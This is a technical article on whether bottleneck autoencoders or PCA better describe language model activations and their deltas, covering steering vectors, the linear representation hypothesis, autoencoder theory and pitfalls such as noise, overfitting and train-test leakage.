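# Bottleneck autoencoders versus PCA as models of language model activations

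## Activations, deltas and what "curved" means

For each token in its input (a word or a fragment of a word), a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, at every layer. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how these models arrive at their output, collect thousands of activations and look for a shorter description of them. Principal component analysis (PCA) gives a flat description, the line, plane or higher-dimensional analogue that passes closest to the data. A bottleneck autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input after compressing it to a few numbers, can give a curved one. The shape of the data determines which method better suits activations, or the differences between them (deltas). Whether that shape affects the language model's output is a separate question, and much of the confusion in the field comes from treating the two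 as one.

### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a way that has become standard among interpretability researchers. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), each with an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feedforward part, which works on each position separately. Each part takes the vector as input and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the vector is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts it into scores for the possible next tokens.

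An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position. We write h(x, ℓ, p) for the activation that the text x produces at layer ℓ and position p. It is a vector with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one, and we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, and rotate the matrices of every layer to match, without changing the model's behavior. A rotation preserves the distances and angles between activations, and whether the cloud of points they form is flat or bent.

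### Four kinds of delta

A delta is the difference between two activations. There are four obvious ways to form one, each changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. In the table, h′ is the activation of a fine-tuned model, which is a copy of the base model after further training.

| Delta | Formula | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Between paired prompts | h(x⁺, ℓ, p) − h(x⁻, ℓ, p) | the text |
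| Between successive layers | h(x, ℓ+1, p) − h(x, ℓ, p) | the depth |
| Between successive tokens | h(x, ℓ, p+1) − h(x, ℓ, p) | the position |
| Between fine-tuned model and base | h′(x, ℓ, p) − h(x, ℓ, p) | the weights |

The paired-prompt delta is the best known because researchers use it for steering, which means changing an activation during a forward pass to change the output. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) subtracts the activation for a prompt such as "hate" from the activation for "love" and adds the difference to the residual stream while the model generates text. A single pair gives a noisy vector, so *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages the deltas of hundreds of pairs. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes a version that takes every delta at the same layer and at the position just before the answer,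 averages them, multiplies the mean by a chosen strength and adds it at that layer. Because the mean is a single vector, it cannot be curved, so PCA or an autoencoder can only describe the shape of the cloud of individual deltas.

The delta between successive layers is exactly what the later layer added to the stream. The delta between successive tokens is harder to interpret, because the two positions hold different words and have different amounts of preceding context. Subtracting the activations of two separately trained models would give nonsense, because the coordinates have no meaning of their own. But a fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so it should have nearly the same coordinates as the base model if the fine-tuning is modest.

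A delta also has a length, which researchers sometimes discard. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) discusses a well-known experiment on refusal in which Arditi and colleagues used one difference vector in two ways. They added it to activations at its original length, and they also scaled it to length one and removed that direction from the activations. Both interventions worked, but they involve different mathematical objects, since the first uses a displacement and the second only a direction. The choice matters when studying curvature because dividing every delta by its length puts them all on a sphere, which is curved whatever the language model does.

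### Manifold, span, chord and geodesic

A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue inside a larger space. It can be flat, like a line or a plane, or curved. Here, a manifold counts as curved when its linear span, the smallest flat subspace that contains it, has more dimensions than the manifold itself. The simplest example is a circle of radius r in a plane, the set of points (r cos θ, r sin θ). Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because one number, the angle θ, fixes a position on it, but its linear span is the whole plane, which has dimension 2.

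Intrinsic dimension and span can differ by much more than one. A corkscrew-shaped wire has intrinsic dimension 1 and a span of 3, and a curve in a language model's residual stream can bend through thousands of dimensions. Real activations also contain noise, which adds a little variance in nearly every available dimension, so researchers count the dimensions needed to capture a fixed share of the variance, often 95 per cent, instead of the full span.

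The chord between two points on the circle, an angle φ apart, is the straight line joining them, with length 2r sin(φ/2). A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under a stated measure of length, so it depends on the measure chosen. The geodesic is the chord if the path may cross the plane, and the shorter arc, with length rφ, if the path must stay on the circle. For points a quarter-turn apart, the chord measures 1.41r and the arc 1.57r. For opposite points, the lengths are 2r and 3.14r, and the midpoint of the chord is the centre of the circle, as far from the curve as a chord can get. At ten degrees, the two lengths differ by only about 0.1%. Straight lines approximate any smooth curve well over short distances, which is one reason a small step along a straight direction can work well where a large one fails.

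Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, measure a geodesic on real activations by fitting a smooth curve and adding up many small straight steps along it. The result depends on how length is defined. Stretching the plane in one direction turns the circle into an ellipse, which changes the lengths of chords and arcs but not the intrinsic dimension or the span. Yao and colleagues point out more generally that such a stretch preserves the dimensions of subspaces but not lengths or angles, and that PCA needs a fixed definition of length because it ranks directions by variance.

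A trajectory is an ordered sequence of activations. It can follow one text across token positions at a fixed layer, as in h(x, ℓ, 1), h(x, ℓ, 2) and so on, or one token up through the layers, as in h(x, 0, p), h(x, 1, p) and so on. The steps of a trajectory are deltas, and their vector sum is the chord from its first point to its last. Unlike a trajectory, a manifold doesn't need an order. For example, the activations for the seven days of the week might lie on a circle even if no text passes through them in sequence. A trajectory, in turn, might zigzag rather than trace a smooth curve.

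### The linear representation hypothesis

Most work on activations assumes that linear structure is enough to describe them. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, state this informally as the idea that a language model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. The intuition goes back to word vectors in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

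Researchers disagree about what the hypothesis rules out. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split it into the claims that every concept lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation is a sum of a few such concepts. They found loops for the days of the week and the months of the year, so they rejected the first claim and kept the second. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), conceded that his team's earlier definition had conflated the two, and argued that "linear" should refer only to additivity. On his account, concepts must combine by addition and a concept must grow stronger by scaling. A circle can satisfy both conditions if each of its points extends into a ray as the concept becomes more intense, and the circle shrinks towards zero as the concept fades.

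Others use "linear" more strictly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) places curved manifolds outside the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form of the hypothesis, in which every concept has its own straight direction, "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that straight directions approximate some concepts well. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes the evidence for curved structure as "abundant and undeniable" in *The World Inside Neural Networks*, and adds in a note that some definitions of "linear" allow for such structure. These researchers are largely describing the same loops and disagreeing about what "linear" means.

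Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write an activation as a sum over the concepts present in the text, ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …, where each ρ is the strength of a concept and each v is a vector of length one inside a subspace that belongs to that concept. If v never changes, this is the ordinary hypothesis with one direction per concept. The broader version lets v vary with the value of the concept (which day, which year) but doesn't specify the path v takes, which may be an arc, a loop or something far more contorted.

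A linear probe is a regression that predicts some quantity from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. It can be accurate even when the activations representing that quantity follow a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict how many characters Claude 3.5 Haiku had processed in the current line of text, and it reached an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. But when they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95 per cent of their variance.

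A linear probe can score this high even when the representation is curved. If points are spread evenly along a half-circle, a linear probe predicts the angle with an R² of 96/π⁴, or 0.986, which is close to the figure for the character count. On a full circle the best linear probe reaches only 0.61, because the angle has to jump somewhere from its highest value back to its lowest. Modell and colleagues suggest why a network might bend a representation further when a gentle arc would already make the quantity readable. A layer takes its input through linear maps, so if later layers are to recover the square or cube of a quantity as well as the quantity itself, the curve has to bend through extra dimensions.

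A linear probe's failure doesn't prove curvature either. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell white pieces from black ones were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which looked like evidence for a nonlinear code. But when researchers trained linear probes on the same activations to tell whether a piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

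### Three claims to keep apart

Papers on curved activations tend to conflate three claims. The *geometry claim* is that the activations lie on or near a curved set. The *compactness claim* is that a nonlinear model, such as a bottleneck autoencoder, describes them with fewer numbers than PCA at the same accuracy. The *dependence claim* is that the language model's behaviour depends on the curve, so that pushing an activation off it changes the output in a way that moving along it would not. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish how a representation is formed from how it is used. A probe can show that an activation contains information, but only an intervention can show that later layers use it.

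Even the geometry claim needs more evidence than a suggestive plot. The seven weekday averages give only seven points, and a smooth curve can be drawn through any seven points. Olah's test in Anthropic's notes is whether something like "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. If intermediate values like this fill the gaps between the days, it makes sense to talk about a curve.

Suppose the activations lie exactly on a circle of radius r. PCA captures half of their variance with one component and all of it with two. An autoencoder could in principle reconstruct most of the circle from a single number by storing the angle, but it also needs two numbers to reconstruct every point exactly. Its encoder is continuous, and any continuous map from a circle to a single number gives some pair of opposite points the same code. The decoder can return only one point for that code, so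 it misses at least one of the pair by r or more. Training can confine the large errors to a short stretch of the circle. The autoencoder has less to gain over PCA if the activations cover only a sixth of the circle. They are just as curved, but one principal component already captures 98.2 per cent of their variance, and a little noise would swamp the rest.

The dependence claim can fail on the same circle. Suppose the later layers respond only to the horizontal coordinate. Moving an activation from the leftmost point to the rightmost then changes the model's output in the same way along the upper arc as along the straight line through the centre, because both paths pass through the same horizontal values in the same order. The activations still lie on a circle, but that shape doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Engels and colleagues cite a similar case from earlier work by Hanna and colleagues,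 who found that the numbers from 0 to 100 were arranged in a U-shape inside a language model but that the arrangement played no causal part.

An experiment testing whether behaviour depends on the curve therefore has to include points off the curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that outputs change smoothly when the researchers steer along a manifold, and takes this as evidence that the manifold influences behaviour. But on the circle just described, the output would change smoothly along both the arc and the straight line. Testing the claim requires comparing outputs along both kinds of path between the same endpoints, as Wurgaft and colleagues do.

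## How PCA and a bottleneck autoencoder reconstruct a vector

PCA and a bottleneck autoencoder each turn a vector x of d numbers into a code z of k numbers, with k much smaller than d, and then turn z back into an approximation x̂ of x. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (Chen, 2026) presents PCA as the simplest method of this kind, one where both steps are linear and an exact solution exists. The procedure is the same whether x is an activation or a delta.

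### PCA step by step

Start with n vectors x₁, …, xₙ.

1. Centre the data by computing the mean μ and subtracting it from every vector.
2. Average the products (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ to get the covariance matrix C, and decompose it into eigenvectors, the directions u for which Cu = λu. These directions are perpendicular to one another, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along its direction.
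3. Keep the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, the principal components, and make them the columns of a matrix U.
4. Project each vector onto them to get its code, z = Uᵀ(x − μ).
5. Map the code back with x̂ = μ + Uz.

Together, the last two steps give the reconstruction formula x̂ = μ + UUᵀ(x − μ).

No other flat k-dimensional model has a smaller total squared error than PCA on the same data. In any flat subspace through the mean, the closest point to x is its perpendicular projection. The centred vector x − μ, its projection and the error form a right-angled triangle, so the squared lengths of the projection and the error add up to the squared length of x − μ. Averaged over the data, the captured variance plus the squared error equals the total variance for any such subspace, so the subspace with the least error captures the most variance.

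The variance along a unit vector v is vᵀCv, where C is the covariance matrix. If we write v in terms of C's eigenvectors, this variance is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest one. With k perpendicular directions, each eigenvalue gets a total weight between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to k, so the total variance is greatest when the k largest eigenvalues get full weight. A flat subspace that misses the mean has a larger average error than a parallel one through the mean, and the difference is the squared distance between the subspace and the mean.

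Explained variance is one minus the total squared error divided by the total variance, 1 − Σ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σ‖xᵢ − μ‖². For PCA, on the data used to fit it, this equals the sum of the k largest eigenvalues divided by the sum of all d. An autoencoder has no eigenvalues, so comparing the two methods requires the first formula. On new data, explained variance can fall below zero if the reconstructions are worse than guessing the mean every time.

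The points (t, t²), with t spread evenly between −1 and 1, lie on a parabola, a curve of intrinsic dimension 1 and span 2. The horizontal coordinate has variance 1/3, the vertical one has variance 4/45, and the two are uncorrelated. The first principal component is therefore the horizontal axis, and it explains 15/19 of the variance, or 79 per cent. With k = 1, PCA moves every point vertically onto the horizontal line at height 1/3.

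### The autoencoder

An autoencoder replaces the two matrix steps with two learned functions, an encoder q that computes z = q(x) and a decoder p that computes x̂ = p(z). Both are usually small neural networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds an offset and applies a nonlinear function such as the S-shaped sigmoid. The loss is the same squared error that PCA minimises, Σ‖xᵢ − p(q(xᵢ))‖². There is generally no formula for the best weights, so training starts from random ones and adjusts them over thousands of steps. Each step passes a batch of vectors through the network, computes how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

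Every reconstruction is p(z) for some code z, so a linear decoder can only produce points on a flat subspace, while a nonlinear one can produce points on a curve or a curved surface. On the parabola, the encoder q(x) = t returns the first coordinate, and the decoder p(z) = (z, z²) reconstructs every point exactly from that one number. This encoder is linear and gives the same code as PCA, so PCA misses the remaining 21 per cent of the variance only because its decoder is linear.

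### Why the gain has to come from the decoder

If the encoder B and decoder A are both linear, the autoencoder reconstructs a centred vector x as ABx, where B has k rows and A has k columns. The reconstructions lie in the k-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of A, so they can't be more accurate than PCA's. They are the same as PCA's when A = U and B = Uᵀ.

It is less obvious that training will find this solution. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) describes the whole loss surface, assuming a covariance matrix of full rank with distinct eigenvalues. The only minimum is the PCA projection. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point, where the loss still decreases in some direction. Most of these saddle points correspond to projecting onto the wrong k eigenvectors, and the error at each is the sum of the eigenvalues left out.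 With ten dimensions and a three-number code, there are 119 such wrong choices. Gradient descent could in theory stall at a saddle point, but Baldi and Hornik thought this unlikely when training updates the weights after only a few examples.

A year earlier, Bourlard and Kamp had proved that a nonlinear encoder doesn't help if the decoder is linear. The reconstructions still lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace, and PCA already finds the best such subspace and the closest point in it to each vector. On the parabola, a one-number code with a linear decoder can't exceed 79 per cent, whatever the encoder. Bourlard and Kamp also showed that a sigmoid encoder can get arbitrarily close to PCA, because small enough weights keep the sigmoid in its nearly straight middle section. They tried this on 60 speech vectors of 16 numbers each, with a five-number code. When they started the network at the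 PCA solution, training couldn't improve on it, and when they started from random weights, training got stuck at higher errors.

*Nonlinear Autoassociation Is Not Equivalent to PCA* argues that networks with nonlinear hidden layers behave differently from PCA and can outperform linear methods at classification. Some researchers had taken the theorem to mean that nonlinear autoencoders are equivalent to PCA in general, which the paper calls a common misperception. The theorem and the paper can both be right, because the theorem limits the total squared error of networks with a linear decoder, and a network with a worse squared error may still have a more useful code.

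Squared error also doesn't always show what an autoencoder has learned. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) constructs data with a hidden direction that the leading eigenvector of the covariance doesn't reveal, so a linear autoencoder misses it. A nonlinear autoencoder can learn this direction, but its test loss doesn't reliably show whether it has. For reconstruction at a given code length, though, only a nonlinear decoder can improve on the best flat model.

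### Kramer's five-layer network

*Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks* (Kramer, 1991) introduced what became the standard architecture. It has an input layer, a wide "mapping" layer of sigmoid units, a narrow bottleneck, a wide "demapping" layer of sigmoid units and an output layer. The design rests on Cybenko's theorem that a network with one hidden layer of enough sigmoid units can approximate any continuous function. The encoder and the decoder each need such a layer, so with the bottleneck there are three hidden layers. Kramer found that a sigmoid bottleneck without the two wide layers often did no better than PCA.

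The bottleneck can be linear. The matrices before and after it then multiply into a single matrix of rank at most k. If we instead trained one matrix to connect the wide layers directly, its rank would not have this limit, and we would lose the compression.

Malthouse's *Limitations of Nonlinear PCA as performed with Generic Neural Networks* describes Kramer's network geometrically. The decoder defines a curve or surface through the data, and the encoder assigns each point a position on it. Ideally the encoder would choose the nearest position, but the nearest position can jump when a point moves slightly. For example, if the curve is a horseshoe, a tiny shift in a point midway between the two arms can change which arm is nearest. The encoder is continuous, so it has to assign the points in between to positions along the bend, which are further away. Malthouse concludes that Kramer's method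 has a larger error than nearest-point projection. It also can't represent curves that cross themselves.

### Kernel PCA

Polynomial kernel PCA lies between PCA and a bottleneck autoencoder. It uses nonlinear features of the data, but it finds its components by solving an eigenvector problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, 1998) introduced the method. It maps each vector x to a much longer vector φ(x) of products of x's entries, then runs ordinary PCA on the longer vectors. In one of the paper's examples, φ(x) lists all five-pixel products in a 16 × 16 image and has nearly ten billion dimensions.

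PCA can work from the dot products between data points alone, so we never need to write out φ(x). The polynomial kernel of degree m, k(x, y) = (x · y)ᵐ, computes the dot product of φ(x) and φ(y) directly from x and y. For two-dimensional vectors and m = 2, multiplying out (x · y)² gives this dot product with φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). A common variant, (x · y + c)ᵐ, adds the lower-degree products.

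The procedure fills an n × n matrix K with the kernel values for all pairs of data points. It centres K by computing K̃ = K − JK − KJ + JKJ, where every entry of J is 1/n, and finds the eigenvectors of K̃. Each eigenvector gives one weight αᵢ per data point. The corresponding entry in the code of a vector x is Σ αᵢ k̃(xᵢ, x), where k̃ is the kernel after the same centring.

Kernel PCA produces a nonlinear encoder but no decoder. PCA in the long space gives a reconstruction there, but usually no vector x maps to it. With the degree-2 map above, φ(1, 0) is (1, 0, 0) and φ(0, 1) is (0, 0, 1). Their midpoint is (½, 0, ½). An x that mapped to this point would need x₁² = x₂² = ½, but then its middle entry would be about 0.71 or −0.71 instead of 0. This is called the pre-image problem, and anyone steering a language model with kernel PCA has to deal with it, because the model can only continue from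 an actual activation.

One workaround is to search for the x whose φ(x) is closest to the reconstruction, but this brings back the risk of local minima. Another is to train a regression from codes to vectors. If that regression is linear, Bourlard and Kamp's result applies, and kernel PCA with the regression can't reconstruct better than PCA with the same code length. We also can't compare the variance that kernel PCA explains in the long space with the variance that PCA explains among activations, because the two measure error in different spaces.

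### Where autoencoders break

An autoencoder that reconstructs vectors less accurately than PCA may have trained badly, which can happen even if it is linear. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) studies networks with tied weights, where the decoder matrix is the transpose of the encoder matrix. Baldi and Hornik's guarantee doesn't cover these networks. If their initial weights are large, training can get trapped in directions where the data don't vary.

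We can see why with a one-number code. If the weight vector points in an empty direction and has squared length a², the reconstructions are all zero. Adding a small component ε towards the data recovers about 2ε² of the variance but adds an error of a²ε² in the empty direction. If a² is greater than 2, the change increases the loss, so the weights stay where they are. Empty directions are common in this field because a few hundred deltas can't span a residual stream with thousands of dimensions.

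Overfitting instead makes the autoencoder look better than it is. A curve that bends enough can pass through any finite set of points, so a one-number code could in principle explain all the variance in the training data, even if the data were pure noise. Kramer's basic safeguard is to have fewer weights than there are numbers in the dataset. For 4,096-dimensional activations, a three-number code and 64 units in each wide layer, the network has 528,899 weights, so under his rule it needs at least 130 activations. He recommends staying well inside the limit, which seems wise for activations because their entries are often correlated and so don't constrain the weights independently. He also suggests holding back part of the data for testing, and treating a test error twice the training error as a sign of overfitting.

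Even a well-trained autoencoder doesn't have a unique code. In the linear case, we can multiply the code by any invertible matrix G and the decoder by G⁻¹ without changing the reconstruction, since ABx = (AG⁻¹)(GB)x. Baldi and Hornik suggested that this was why earlier experimenters hadn't noticed the connection with PCA, since training makes the hidden units contribute roughly equally instead of giving each one a principal component. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved that penalizing a linear autoencoder's squared weights removes most of this freedom. The autoencoder then recovers the principal directions themselves, though it shrinks the data along them.

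A nonlinear autoencoder has far more freedom, because any invertible function can relabel the code if the decoder undoes it. Suppose one network encodes a position z on a curve as z and another encodes it as z³, each with a matching decoder. Their reconstructions are identical, but halfway between the codes 0 and 1, the first network decodes to position 0.5 and the second to 0.79. With two or more code numbers, relabelling can also change the path between two points, not just the speed along it. Latent interpolation therefore depends on which of many equally accurate codes training happened to find.

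The last problem is topological, and neither more data nor a larger network removes it. A continuous autoencoder can't compress every point on a circle to a single number and reconstruct them all. In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) trained a five-layer network with a one-number code on evenly spaced points on a circle. It reconstructed most of the circle well but failed around one "break point", where it mapped neighbouring inputs to points all around the circle. The loss there was about 1,000 times that of a typical point. The size of this region hardly depended on the network's width or depth, and it shrank only very slowly with more training.

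The break appeared at a random point on the circle, unless part of the circle had few training points, in which case it appeared there. With the settings Batson and colleagues used, the break appeared once the circle had 15 or more points. A loop of seven weekday averages would fall below that number, while a loop of thousands of individual activations would exceed it. An autoencoder that compresses a sphere to a two-number code fails in the same way, with a hole around one point.

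Batson and colleagues also found that an autoencoder can accurately reconstruct points from a region where it had no training data. They simulated particle collisions, each described by 12 numbers but confined to a five-dimensional surface, and removed a band of them from the training set. The network reconstructed collisions from the missing band about as well as the rest. A low reconstruction error between Tuesday and Wednesday would therefore not show that a language model has any activations there.

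A longer code removes the tear. *Autoencoding Dynamics* (2025) proves that a continuous encoder and decoder can reconstruct a manifold perfectly if and only if the manifold fits into the code space without tearing or overlapping itself. It also shows that a code with only as many numbers as the manifold's intrinsic dimension can always reconstruct large parts of the manifold perfectly. *Why should autoencoders work?* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2023) likewise proves that such a code works up to small errors. These results are compatible with Batson's break point because a very large error confined to a tiny region adds little to the average error.

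Batson and colleagues confirmed that a network with a two-number code reconstructs the circle almost perfectly. Scholz, Fraunholz and Selbig describe a circular version of Kramer's network, in which the code is an angle and so has no endpoints where the circle would have to be cut. An ordinary two-number code has no advantage over PCA on a flat circle, because PCA also needs only two components. But two numbers are enough for any closed curve that doesn't cross itself, while PCA needs one component for each dimension the curve spans. For a loop that spans six dimensions, the autoencoder could use two numbers where PCA needs six.

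## When an autoencoder should beat PCA on activation deltas

An autoencoder should reconstruct deltas better than PCA at the same code length when three conditions hold. First, the code has fewer numbers than the deltas' linear span has dimensions, since PCA with one component per dimension is already exact. Second, the curve that the deltas lie near bends far compared with the noise around it. Third, the samples are close enough together along the curve to reveal the bend. Activations can meet all three conditions while their deltas meet none, because subtraction changes the shape of the data and often adds noise.

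*Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (Pottier, Lesueur and Thorin, 2026) gives a clear example of data that span many more dimensions than the code has. The data are 477 images of an office, each with 49,152 numbers, filmed while the camera turned through a full circle. The images form a closed loop, which has intrinsic dimension 1 but bends through many dimensions. Going from one component to three cut a linear model's error by only a quarter. A nonlinear autoencoder with a two-number code had a tenth of the three-component model's error.

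### Bend against noise

For points spread evenly along an arc of the unit circle, where a is half the arc's angle in radians, the variance along the chord between the arc's ends is 1/2 − sin(2a)/(4a), and the total variance is 1 − (sin a / a)². The share of the total variance that one-component PCA explains is the first quantity divided by the second. This share is 98 per cent for a 60-degree arc, 84 per cent for a half circle, 67 per cent for three quarters of a circle and 50 per cent for the full circle.

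Adding independent noise of variance 0.01 in each of 100 dimensions to the full circle doubles the total variance from 1 to 2, even though the noise's standard deviation in any one direction is only a tenth of the radius. One-component PCA now explains about 25 per cent of the total. An ideal one-number autoencoder, which finds the nearest point on the circle, explains about 50 per cent. Two-component PCA explains about 51 per cent, slightly more than the autoencoder, because it also keeps the noise that pushes points towards or away from the centre. The autoencoder still nearly matches two-component PCA using one number instead of two, but no model with a short code can explain much more than half the variance.

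The same noise completely hides the bend in the 60-degree arc. The bend adds a variance of only 0.0016 in its direction, where the noise already contributes 0.01. Fitting the curve perfectly would raise the explained variance by less than 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from the differences between training runs.

The number of samples an autoencoder needs depends mostly on the intrinsic dimension of the data. Sampling every ten degrees takes 36 samples on a circle, 1,296 on a surface with two independent angles, and 46,656 with three. PCA doesn't need this coverage because it only estimates a covariance matrix. *PCA-Boosted Autoencoders for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction in Low Data Regimes* (2022) notes that autoencoders typically need significantly more data than PCA when training starts from random weights. This makes them harder to use for steering, where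 a normal dataset has a few hundred prompt pairs.

### What subtraction does to a curve

In the simplest case, a change to the prompt shifts every activation by the same vector c. Whatever curve the original activations lie on, subtracting them from the shifted ones leaves only c plus noise, so the deltas have no structure for PCA or an autoencoder to learn.

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something close to this for the mean deltas of six concepts. A single component accounts for at least 68 per cent of the variance in every model tested, and the paper attributes it to a shared signal that "the prompt has been modified". These are averages, so the individual deltas could follow a curve around them. If the data were centred, the shared component can't be perfectly constant, because centring removes a constant. It is easy to forget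 to centre deltas, and the first component then mostly reproduces the mean, so PCA appears to explain a great deal.

A fixed step around a circle, by contrast, gives deltas that form another circle, so an autoencoder keeps its advantage over one-component PCA. If the first activation sits at angle θ on the unit circle and the second at θ + φ, with φ the same for every pair, the delta has length 2 sin(φ/2) and a direction that turns with θ. For example, if the days of the week lay evenly on a unit circle, subtracting each day from the next would give seven points on a circle of radius 0.87.

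The autoencoder loses most of that advantage if the step varies. When the two activations are at unrelated angles, their difference can be anywhere in a disc of radius 2. The deltas then have an intrinsic dimension of 2 and span two dimensions, so two-component PCA reconstructs them exactly and an autoencoder can't improve on it. The table gives the explained variance for each case without noise.

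| Relation between the two activations | Shape of the deltas | PCA, k = 1 | Autoencoder, k = 1 | PCA, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | A point | no variance to explain | no variance to explain | no variance to explain |
| Fixed step round a circle | A circle | 50% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated positions on a circle | A filled disc | 50% | 81% with one ring | 100% |

The 81 per cent in the last row comes from an autoencoder that stores only each delta's angle and decodes it to a point on a ring of radius 4/π, the average length of the deltas. It beats one-component PCA by a wide margin even though the data fill a flat disc, so a large gap at k = 1 is poor evidence that the deltas lie on a curve.

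The autoencoder can keep an advantage even with variable steps if the loop spans more dimensions. For example, the differences between points on the loop (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) form a two-dimensional surface that spans all six dimensions. An autoencoder could in principle reconstruct these differences from three numbers, while PCA needs six. But the autoencoder has to learn a surface instead of a curve, which takes many more samples.

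Subtraction also increases the noise. If both activations carry independent noise of variance σ² in each direction, the delta carries noise of variance 2σ². When the activations lie on the unit circle and the step is fixed, the deltas also lie on a circle, but its radius is large enough to make up for the added noise only if the step exceeds a quarter-turn. With a ten-degree step and the noise from the earlier example, the deltas lie on a circle of radius 0.17, blurred by noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 in every direction, so the ring that was obvious in the activations is no longer visible.

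Noise that the two activations share cancels in the delta. If each activation's noise has variance σ² and the two noise terms have correlation ρ, the delta's noise variance is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is below σ² when ρ exceeds one half. This is a good reason to use closely matched prompts. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) grouped activations from 14 language models by the next token in the text. In 13 of the models, 79 to 91 per cent of the variance lay within these groups, and the paper attributes this within-group variance to differences in context. Taking deltas between prompts that share most of their text should cancel part of that variance, while deltas between unrelated texts would double it.

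### Gains without a curve

A ring can explain more variance than one-component PCA even when the data contain no curve. The filled disc is one example, and a round Gaussian cloud in the plane is another. For the Gaussian cloud, one-component PCA explains 50 per cent of the variance, while a ring at the cloud's average distance from the centre explains π/4, or 79 per cent. The ring keeps this advantage on fresh samples from the same cloud, so testing on held-out data doesn't reveal that there is no curve.

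*On principal curves with a length constraint* (Delattre and Fischer, 2017) proves that the squared error of the best curve through a distribution keeps falling as its permitted length grows, until the error reaches zero. The paper illustrates the method on a Gaussian cloud and on a uniformly filled square, where the fitted curve winds through the interior. *Principal Manifolds* (Meng and Eloyan, 2017) instead limits bending by adding a penalty on curvature to the squared error. With an infinite penalty the method reduces to PCA, and with no penalty the fitted manifold can pass through every data point. The best curve therefore depends on how much length or bending the researcher allows. In an autoencoder, network size and training time set that limit indirectly.

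*Saddlepoints in Unsupervised Least Squares* (Gerber, 2021) shows why test error often can't be used to choose the right network size. Gerber trained three networks with one-number codes on points scattered around a spiral. The smallest underfitted, the middle one followed the spiral well, and the largest wound back and forth through the noise but had the lowest test error. A curve through the middle of the data is a saddle point of the squared error, and one way to reduce the error further is to let the curve wiggle into the surrounding noise. Test points come from the same noisy band as the training points, so the wiggles bring the curve closer to them too.

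This danger is greatest when most of the variance lies in a few directions, because a curve can cover a low-dimensional space much more easily than a high-dimensional one. With equal noise in 100 directions, the single ring explains 1.6 per cent of the variance and PCA explains 1 per cent, a difference too small to be mistaken for a discovery.

Clusters of deltas can produce the same gain. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) forms pairs by giving the same prompt two different answer tokens. Suppose a dataset of this kind mixes three answer formats (A or B, yes or no, true or false), and each format gives a tight cluster of deltas. If the clusters sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, one-component PCA explains 50 per cent of the variance between them. An autoencoder can explain almost all of it with one number by fitting a curve through all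 three corners. But the language model may never produce a delta between the corners, so the curve there may not match any real deltas.

Near-duplicate prompts create a different problem when they are split between the training and test sets. If a dataset has 200 source prompts with five paraphrases each, and a researcher trains on a random 80 per cent of the 1,000 deltas, more than 99 per cent of the test deltas will have at least one paraphrase of the same prompt in the training set. An autoencoder that has memorised the locations of the 200 prompts scores well on this test without learning anything about the space between them. PCA gains much less from this leak, because a few components can't store 200 separate locations.

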